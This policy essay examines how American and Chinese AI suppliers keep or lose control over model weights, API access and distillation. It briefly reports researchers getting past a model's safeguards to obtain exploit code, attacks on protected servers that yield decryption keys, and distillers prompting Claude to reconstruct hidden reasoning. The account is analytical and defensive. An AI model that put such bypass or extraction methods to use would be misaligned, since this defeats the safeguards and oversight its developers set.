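China is a customer for chips and rented compute, but it is the main supplier of model weights. The leading American developers do not release the weights of their best models, while at least seven Chinese developers release the weights of highly capable ones, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI. Any leverage from supplying weights would therefore be mostly Beijing's, over foreign users of Chinese models. Those models also weaken Washington's leverage, because buyers denied access to American AI can use them instead.

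### Three ways to hand over a model

A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, or license them to a named customer, who receives the files under a contract. It can also install a closed model on servers in the customer's country and keep the files encrypted, which is called sealed hosting.

| Arrangement | Who can copy the usable files | What the supplier can still withdraw |
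|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone | Later versions |
| Licensed files | The customer | Later versions, technical support and, if the contract allows, legal permission |
| Sealed hosting | Only the supplier, if the encryption holds | All of these, and the key that unlocks the model |

Moonshot presented its open model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the full weights by July 27, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

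A supplier can't recall model weights after releasing them because every copy works as well as the original and runs without contacting the developer. Moonshot could take a model off its download page, but that would only stop new downloads from that page. It wouldn't know how many copies existed or who held them. Even a customer who agreed to delete the files couldn't prove that no copy remained.

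A contract with a named customer limits who receives the weights but doesn't prevent leaks. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a model that Mistral had shared with that company. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which can help a developer find out who leaked a file but can't undo the leak.

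### Sealed hosting and its limits

Sealed hosting is meant to let a developer revoke access to weights it has already shipped. The developer ships the weights encrypted and keeps the key. When the customer's server starts, its processor sets aside memory that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read, then sends the developer a signed report on its hardware and software. If the report matches what the developer expects, the developer releases the key into the protected memory, where the server decrypts the weights. The developer can cut the customer off by refusing the next request for a key.

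How quickly the developer can stop the model depends on how often the server needs a new key. If it needs one every day, the developer can stop the model within a day, but a network failure lasting a day would stop it too. A customer running a hospital system or an air force would want a much longer interval, which would also let it keep using the model for longer after a cut-off.

Since August 2025 Google has offered its closed Gemini models on servers in a customer's own building, including servers with no internet connection. Singapore's government technology agency was among the first customers. Because the customer's data never leaves the building, this arrangement protects the data from foreign surveillance much better than an API does. The supplier also can't shut down a disconnected server remotely. To cut off a customer, it would have to rely on a key or license with an expiry date,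 and on withholding updates.

Server protection is weakest against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to the memory of protected servers and extracted the secret keys used to sign reports that a server is protected. With those keys, an owner can pass off an ordinary machine as a protected one, and the developer will send it the key to decrypt the model weights. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, exclude this kind of physical attack from the threats their protection covers.

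A bank is unlikely to attack its supplier's servers this way, since it would risk a lawsuit and its reputation for a model it can already use. A government could seize the machines and spend months attacking them, and it would need to succeed only once. Sealed hosting therefore seems reasonable for allies, who mainly want to keep their data at home, but a poor choice for China if Washington wants to be sure of getting the model back.

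### What a holder can do alone

Anyone with usable weights can run the model, train it further on new data, or use its answers to train a smaller one. Further training can change behavior that the original developer built in. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons, and published the result. DeepSeek had already permitted this by releasing R1 under a license that allows almost any use.

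Adapting and running an open model costs much less than training a leading one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country can adapt an open model to its own language and needs for less than $10 million. A country's own servers to run such models for government and critical services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training a leading model from scratch could cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, according to projections they cite.

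The holder of a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3's compressed weights alone would fill 18 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a working service needs more to handle users' requests. Almost any government can get a few dozen chips, even if it has to buy them from smugglers. But serving millions of people takes many thousands, so a country that no longer depends on a foreign model may still depend on a foreign chip supplier. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.

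It also needs newer versions, though how much it needs them depends on the work. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3's hacking abilities with those of the leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. In a separate test on 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

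The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them than these scores suggest. Still, a country that relied on Kimi K3 would be well behind on the hardest security work. It would lose much less on routine defense, such as sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first. Woodward and Rogoyski think this work doesn't require a leading model.

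A model also gets easier to replace as it ages. Better methods alone halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that takes 100 units of compute to train today would take about 35 a year from now. A supplier that refuses to license its current model can expect the refusal to matter less each year, unless it keeps producing better models.

### Chinese models as a substitute

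A Chinese model is often the best one available to people whom American companies don't serve. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 percent of the market in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, all countries where American AI services are restricted or absent. Its share was very small in most Western countries.

These figures measure use of DeepSeek, not possession of its weights. The free app runs on DeepSeek's servers, so DeepSeek can cut off a user in Minsk just as an American company can cut off a customer. It can't do that to a Belarusian ministry that runs the downloaded model on its own machines. The published weights also matter to app users, because another company could offer them the same model.

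Downloads suggest that the appeal goes well beyond countries under sanctions. By January 2026, people and automated systems had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because one company's software may fetch the same file thousands of times. Goujon and colleagues provide better evidence, reporting that companies, including American ones, pay for closed models for complicated tasks and move routine tasks to cheap open ones.

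A company that already works this way has a substitute in place before any cut-off, and its staff know how to run it. This reduces US leverage even if the company keeps buying from OpenAI or Anthropic.

China's gains are less clear. According to Goujon and colleagues, Beijing accepts that its developers have less compute and aims to widely spread cheap models that are nearly as good as the best. Chinese companies could then sell robots, network equipment and other devices that work with these models, and push for technical standards that suit Chinese products. But Goujon and colleagues stress that this works only if foreign markets stay open to those products. A developer that publishes a model gains goodwill and some paying customers for its own servers, but earns no fees from those who run the model elsewhere.

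It also gives China very little power to punish. Under the assumptions used earlier, the hypothetical lab would lose 15.9 months' worth of supply over two years if it lost its supplier of weights and had no substitute. If another country's open model were 80 percent as good, the loss would fall to 4.6 months. Beijing also couldn't target one country by withholding a model, since a published model is available to everyone.

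*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that the growing use of Chinese open models abroad has raised concerns in Washington about China's progress. After reports in July 2026 that the US government might limit access to these models, 179 founders and companies wrote to the White House science office and the Commerce Secretary in protest. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open models, arguing that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite about Chinese models.

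The letter asked officials to treat Chinese models differently depending on whether a Chinese company operates them or an American company runs them on its own servers. That distinction makes sense for leverage, because only in the first case can someone in China cut off access. It doesn't settle whether the weights are safe, because a developer could have trained hidden behavior into them, and a user who has the file can't reliably rule that out.

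A ban would also affect third countries. If the United States pressed its allies to follow, they could lose access to Chinese models because of that pressure and to American models because of US export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of any open model they might need, along with the servers to run it, rather than rely on the download site.

### Beijing's draft export controls

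China has begun to develop a legal means of restricting future releases of model weights. In July 2026 its Ministry of Commerce asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign downloads of weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Foreign customers could still have used the models as a service. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that the talks also covered tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology.

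Nine days after that report, President Xi said in a speech that open source should be encouraged, and many thought this settled the matter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi turned next to security and control, and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these with encouraging open source.

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). One ban in the draft would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Another would cover AI that generates malicious code. AI that helps find software flaws would be restricted, so exporting it would require a license.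 The draft's effect will depend largely on how officials classify general-purpose models that can do both.

In an interview with the state news agency Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson explained how the rules would treat the different ways of supplying a restricted model (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

| How a Chinese company supplies a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
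| Through an API, an app or a website | Not a controlled export |
| As a small version running on the user's own device | Not a controlled export |
| By publishing the weights | Automatic license |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Controlled, but an automatic license is possible |
| On other servers abroad | Needs a license |

The rows on servers reflect how much control the company keeps. Beijing worries less when a company keeps the model on its own machines, because the company can withdraw it. Open publication is an exception. It gives up all control but still gets an automatic license, while a private deal with one foreign customer may not. Beijing seems to value the spread of Chinese models more than control over individual buyers, at least for now. The draft also excludes technology that is already public, which is sensible because a license requirement could not bring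 it back.

Even an automatic license gives officials a point at which they could stop a release. While the ministries work on the final list, companies must already register by reporting the recipient, country, intended use and expected price before they license any of the listed technologies abroad. According to a social media account tied to Chinese state television, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop open releases, though it isn't doing so.

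Beijing could use private licensing to put pressure on a particular country, by approving deals for friendly governments and delaying others. The spokesperson promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted. But licensing gives Beijing little to bargain with as long as the same developers publish models of similar quality. To gain leverage from weights, it would first have to stop most of the open releases that made the models popular.

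### The American control on closed weights

The United States had a control on model weights on its books for 22 months but never enforced it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the list of controlled items, as entry 4E091. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), exporting these weights anywhere would have required a license, with a presumption of denial for companies based outside the United States and a group of close allies (18, according to Woodward and Rogoyski). Companies based in the United States or these allied countries could have received weights without a license if they stored them in a facility that met set security standards.

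The control exempted open models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting it would achieve little when anyone could download a model at least as good. Foreign developers could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing stronger open models. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 might well have had this effect.

A weakness of renting out compute is that the customer leaves with the trained model. Two provisions would have addressed this. The first extended the control to weights that foreign companies trained abroad on restricted American chips. The second applied when a US subsidiary of a foreign company, such as a Chinese one, rented American servers to train a model above the threshold. The cloud provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to take the weights out of the country and, if so, apply for a license or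 tell the customer that one was needed.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but BIS dropped the whole Diffusion Rule that month after protests from industry and partner countries. The remote access rule removed entry 4E091 in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes, and did not add a new control on weights to replace it.

The practical loss is probably small for American models. Even without a rule, OpenAI and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep their weights from Chinese companies, so the control would mostly have affected which foreign data centers they could use and how much security they needed there. The loss is larger for rented compute. BIS now limits how many chips a Chinese company can use in a foreign data center, but no specific control stops the company from copying out the models it trains there. BIS kept its general powers over AI models and used them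 against Anthropic in June 2026.

### License terms and theft

Developers who publish weights often attach conditions, but these have done little to restrain users who don't fear a lawsuit. Meta's Llama license banned military use, yet in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorized but had no way to stop it. Days later, Meta gave American defense agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

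License terms work better on large companies with assets in countries whose courts will enforce them. Meta also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license, and few companies of that size would risk ignoring the requirement. Licenses are therefore most useful as a tool of state pressure against law-abiding companies in friendly countries.

Rivals can also get model weights by stealing them. In 2024, researchers at RAND counted 38 ways to do this, including breaking in over the network and recruiting employees. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign government stealing the weights of a leading American model. But in January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China.

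The owner of stolen weights would still have all its files and might see no sign of the theft, so the lack of confirmed cases is only modest reassurance. A theft would also undo every other restriction on that model at once, though the thief would still need chips to run it and would not receive the next version.

The large size of weight files helps developers protect them from theft. A model's answers are short, so a developer can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights without slowing its service. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a file as large as Kimi K3's in about three hours. At a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take 13 days, giving security staff more time to notice. Anthropic has used such limits since May 2025. A developer that gives the files to a customer loses this protection because the customer runs the network.

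## API access and the power to withdraw it

A developer that sells access to a model through an API keeps the model on its own servers, so it decides whether to answer each request, which model to use and what records to keep. This gives the supplier finer control than any other channel. In June 2026 the US government used that control for its own purposes. Within hours, a model that had gone on sale three days earlier was unavailable everywhere, including in the United States.

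### What a supplier can refuse

Each request from a customer's software includes a key that identifies the account. The supplier's servers check the key, note where the request comes from and often screen its content before passing it to the model. The supplier can therefore close one account, refuse all traffic from a country, or block one kind of request and answer everything else. It can also put a weaker model behind the API, and the customer's software may keep running without anyone noticing the change at first.

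Anthropic has used several of these controls on its two most advanced models of June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a request is blocked, the user receives a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which annoyed users but left a margin for error.

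An API supplier can also learn more about its customers by reading their requests than a cloud provider can by counting chip-hours. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it used the data attached to requests to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

Withdrawing API access does not take back what the customer has already received, such as a program written with Fable 5 or a flaw found with its help.

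### Which Chinese customers the companies exclude

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have different policies on Chinese customers. OpenAI had never included China among the countries it served, but developers there used its API anyway. In June 2024 the company told them it would take extra steps to block their traffic from July 9, as Lin reported for BTW Media. Its only public explanation was that it didn't support access from the affected regions. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wants to "work with China"* lists Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria among the other places where OpenAI's API is unavailable.

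OpenAI's block depends on where the customer is, and Chinese companies have offices in many countries. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reports that both companies confirmed in July 2026 that they had served Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having links to the Chinese military, but the listing doesn't make such sales illegal. OpenAI says it allows certain Chinese-owned companies to use its models in countries where it can monitor them for misuse. In June it suspended users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, which here means training a rival model on the answers of OpenAI's models. Google offers its services in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation, and says that sophisticated users can get around geographical limits.

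Anthropic has the strictest policy. Since September 2025 it has denied access to any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another region it doesn't serve. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that the Chinese government can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services. Anthropic also worried that they would build military applications with its models, and that they would use distillation to compete with American companies, which is a commercial concern as well as a security one.

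Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary could therefore buy from Google the kind of API access that Anthropic refused to sell it. One developer's refusal puts little pressure on a customer that can buy from another.

### Resale through intermediaries

Customers whom a developer refuses can also buy access from resellers, who hold accounts that the developer believes belong to permitted customers. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and the network replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. Anthropic knows only about the networks it has caught, so total resale could be much larger.

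A developer can read requests sent through a reseller but may not know who wrote them, much as a cloud provider may not know who is behind a shell company. But the developer can end the supply immediately by closing the reseller's account, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working for years. Buyers who go through a reseller also get a worse product than direct customers, because their service may stop at any moment and the reseller can see everything they ask.

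### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On June 12, after the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

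Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. It couldn't comply in any other way because it had no reliable means of checking a user's nationality in real time. Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, reported late that night that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

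The shutdown was extremely fast but not at all precise, because the Commerce Department had chosen to define the cutoff by nationality, which Anthropic's records didn't contain. An API supplier can easily single out an account, a payment card or a network address, but it doesn't normally check the nationality of its customers' employees.

The eventual solution was much narrower. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump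 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

Anthropic maintains that the reported technique exposed nothing special. In its tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the company is right, the government withdrew a model worldwide over abilities that a Chinese developer already offered.

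OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request, without a formal order. On June 26, it made GPT-5.6 available only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The company agreed but didn't want such a process to "become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). On July 8, the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch.

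In June, the threat of lost sales changed the conduct of American developers. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, faster reports of misuse and computing power for official testing. There is no sign that any foreign government or company conceded anything.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order's legal basis was new and looks fragile. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it needs a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers the department relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such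 as China and Russia. The government had never used these powers to require a license for every foreign person.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Users send and receive text while the model stays on the server. The Commerce Department set aside BIS's long-standing advice on remote access and treated such use as a "release" of the model. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But BIS had earlier said that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

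The government could argue that a customer who asks enough questions can reproduce the model, so access amounts to a transfer. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as an export of this kind. Another theory is that an individual answer could count as technology if someone needed it to make a controlled item. That might justify controlling some answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole.

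Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to rule on it. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority. The November rule on rented compute doesn't help with a model running on servers in the United States.

### How other governments and companies reacted

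Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the order ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The G7 countries discussed an arrangement for trusted partners. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

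The day after the shutdown, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, which customers could download and run on their own hardware in any country. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three competitors' announcements as responses to the order. That is plausible for the marketing, but a model like GLM-5.2 can't be trained in a day, so Z.AI must have been planning the release already.

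There is much less evidence that customers switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese open models had less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the usage among its top models in 2026. The article appeared on July 1, so most of that rise must have come before the order. People also use OpenRouter because it makes changing models easy, so their choices are a poor guide to what a bank or a ministry will do. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen, but both projects chose Qwen before June.

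James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that European and Asian customers are now looking to "less erratic" suppliers, but he gives no figures. The order's main effect was probably to strengthen the case of people who already wanted an alternative, and any large shift in spending will likely take longer to show.

A customer that switched to a Chinese supplier's API could still lose access, because it would depend on Beijing's restraint instead of Washington's. In July, AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access, even to models that developers hadn't released yet. Customers are protected from both governments only if they have downloaded a copy of the model.

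Woodward and Rogoyski see a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterward kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Russia revived its own system, China built BeiDou, and Europe built Galileo even though most of Europe was allied with the United States throughout. Together, these systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Preparing for the loss of an AI model costs less because countries can adapt an open one, so they may be quicker to do it.

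### What switching costs a customer

Changing API supplier is often a small job. The customer points its software at another model, adjusts the instructions it sends and tests the results. A regulated company may also have to get the new model approved. Moving an agent that works on its own for hours is probably harder than moving a program that summarizes documents, because small differences between models add up over many steps. The customer also loses any model the supplier fine-tuned for it, since those weights stay on the supplier's servers.

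We can't learn much about these costs from the June shutdown, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. Woodward and Rogoyski mention businesses that had already built the withdrawn models into their operations and had to stop mid-task, but most customers could go back to the models they had used the week before.

When OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, developers had about two weeks' notice, and Chinese companies immediately urged them to switch, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools*. The block gave those companies a group of potential customers who needed a new supplier. Two years later, China was the leading source of open models. The block may have had little to do with that, and Chinese developers kept using American models through resellers, but it plainly didn't leave them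 helpless.

How much a customer loses depends mainly on how good the next-best model is. The table shows how many months' worth of supply the invented lab from earlier would lose over two years if it could switch to a substitute immediately.

| Quality of the substitute, relative to continued supply | Loss of API access | Loss of new chip deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 23.2 | 6.7 |
| 50 percent | 12.0 | 6.7 |
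| 80 percent | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 90 percent | 2.4 | 2.2 |

If the lab has a substitute that is 90 percent as good, losing API access sets it back only slightly more than losing new chips. In every case with a substitute, taking a month to switch would add less than a month to the API customer's loss.

China has better substitutes for American models than for American chips, at least in the quantities its companies want. If the lab could find a model 90 percent as good but chips only half as good, losing its chip supplier would set it back 6.7 months, compared with 2.4 months for losing its API supplier. The API supplier would then have less leverage, even though it has the finest control over access. These percentages are only guesses, and they differ by task. An API supplier would have considerably more leverage over the hardest security work, where Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American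 models.

### When a cut-off hits allies

The June order took away little access that China was allowed to have. Anthropic had refused to serve Chinese-owned companies for nine months, so they could lose only the access they were getting through resellers or false accounts. Cutting off that access may have been part of the point. According to Tech Policy Press, American officials suspected that people in China could reach advanced American models and use them to attack critical infrastructure. But an order against all foreigners is a blunt way to stop a few who are hiding their identity, and most of those it affected were customers the United States had wanted to win. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations discussed the order in the podcast *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026). A widely shared line from the podcast was that Canadians couldn't use the models while loopholes still let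 China have the chips behind them.

A cut-off of this kind probably weakens Washington's leverage over China, mostly through its effect on other countries. European and Asian governments that want a fallback are potential customers for Z.AI and Moonshot, and their money and attention would improve the same models that Chinese users turn to when they lose access to American ones. Washington also needs these governments to inspect data centers and stop smuggling, and each sudden ban gives them a reason to cooperate less.

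One could argue, however, that a government makes its threats more believable by shutting down its own country's best product, because doing so shows that it will accept heavy losses. Access can also give a government influence over countries other than China. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. But Canada had done nothing to lose its access, so other buyers have little reason to think that good behavior will protect theirs.

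An order requiring every American developer to cut off only Chinese-owned customers would avoid most of this damage. The companies could enforce it by checking ownership records instead of passports, as Anthropic already tries to do. It would also threaten access that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent could still lawfully buy in July 2026. Resellers and China's own models would weaken the order, as resellers already weaken Anthropic's ban.

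### Should a government have this power?

The case for government control over access starts with the harm the best models could do. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the June order but accept that if the safeguards on a model like Mythos failed, it could give a hostile user real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure. McGuire thinks that companies based in China shouldn't get the most advanced American models, wherever they use them. Voluntary policies haven't achieved that. A developer that refuses a customer may lose the revenue to a competitor, and a rule that applied to every developer would remove that risk. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends controlling the use of running models as well as the supply of chips, on the grounds that people will find a way around any single control.

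A supplier could also use its power to withdraw access in bargaining. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests offering China tightly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for restraint. An API suits such an offer better than any other channel, because the supplier could monitor how China used the model and cut off access if Beijing broke the agreement. The supplier would still have to decide which software flaws it was willing to help a rival find.

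Critics respond that denying access achieves little when others have similar abilities. Lewis counts at least four other countries at or near the American level in hacking, and believes that American forces owe their advantage more to skill than to tools. Chatham House adds that excluding allied defenders and foreign AI safety institutes leaves everyone less prepared for a shared crisis. The order also kept some of Anthropic's own engineers from using its best models. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, but the order would have affected a smaller share because it exempted citizens and permanent residents.

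Other objections concern who holds the power and how openly they use it. The Commerce Department published no criteria for the June order, and the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a separate matter. The Center for American Progress warns that a president with secret control over releases could favor a company his family had invested in, or give one party better models before an election. In August the administration reportedly finalized a framework for reviewing new models before release but kept it secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, as Allen (2026) announced in September in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In October, Conner (2026) still couldn't establish in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

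Many of these critics would rather limit the power than abolish it. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Secrecy may frighten an American developer into cooperating, but published rules would also make the power more useful as a lever over foreign customers, who can't meet conditions they haven't been told about.

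## Distillation: copying a model through its answers

An API customer keeps every answer it receives and can use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model trained on them the "student". Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The leading American companies forbid customers to build competing models this way, but they and the US government accuse most of the best-known Chinese developers of doing it on a large scale.

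### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In the simplest form of distillation, the student reads a prompt and the teacher's answer, and training adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to write that same answer. Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

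Loss = −[ln q(y₁) + ln q(y₂) + … + ln q(yₙ)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer. q(y₁) is the probability the student gives the first token after reading the prompt, and each later probability also depends on the tokens before it. A token that the student gives a 25 percent probability adds 1.39 to the loss. If training raises that probability to 50 percent, the token adds only 0.69. Developers use the same formula to train models on ordinary web pages, but a teacher's answers come from a model that already does the task well.

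The text of an answer shows only which tokens the teacher picked. Suppose the sentence so far is "The glass fell and", and the teacher gives "broke" a probability of 60 percent, "shattered" 35 percent and "bounced" 5 percent. A student that sees only "broke" doesn't learn that "shattered" was nearly as good. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead. A common version of the loss for each position in the text is:

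Loss = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) ÷ q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The student learns more from each sentence by matching probabilities, but most API suppliers show only those of the few most likely tokens, or none at all. A rival distilling a closed model therefore has to work mainly from text, while anyone who holds a model's weights can compute all the probabilities.

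A teacher can also help without giving the student anything to copy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and receives a score, and the training process adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A simple program can score a math answer or a piece of code, but not an essay. A stronger model can grade the essay against a list of criteria and write the thousands of practice problems that this training needs.

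The most useful text for a distiller is usually the teacher's reasoning. Current models work through a hard problem at length before they answer, and a student learns much more from several thousand tokens of reasoning than from a ten-token final answer. Developers of closed models mostly hide this reasoning or show only a summary, so distillers work hard to extract it.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026

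On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Basis for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against criteria, answers that would pass Chinese censorship | Request data that led to individual researchers |
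| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools and operate a computer, coding, data analysis, image understanding | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request data, network infrastructure and timing that fitted its public product plans |

For all three, Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

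MiniMax accounts for almost 80 percent of the total and DeepSeek for about 1 percent, but DeepSeek chose its requests carefully. It gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them, which produces worked examples even when the supplier hides the real reasoning. In a later phase, Moonshot also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax would have had little reason to hurry if the older model's answers had been good enough, so distillers probably want a continuing supply of answers from new models, not just one large collection.

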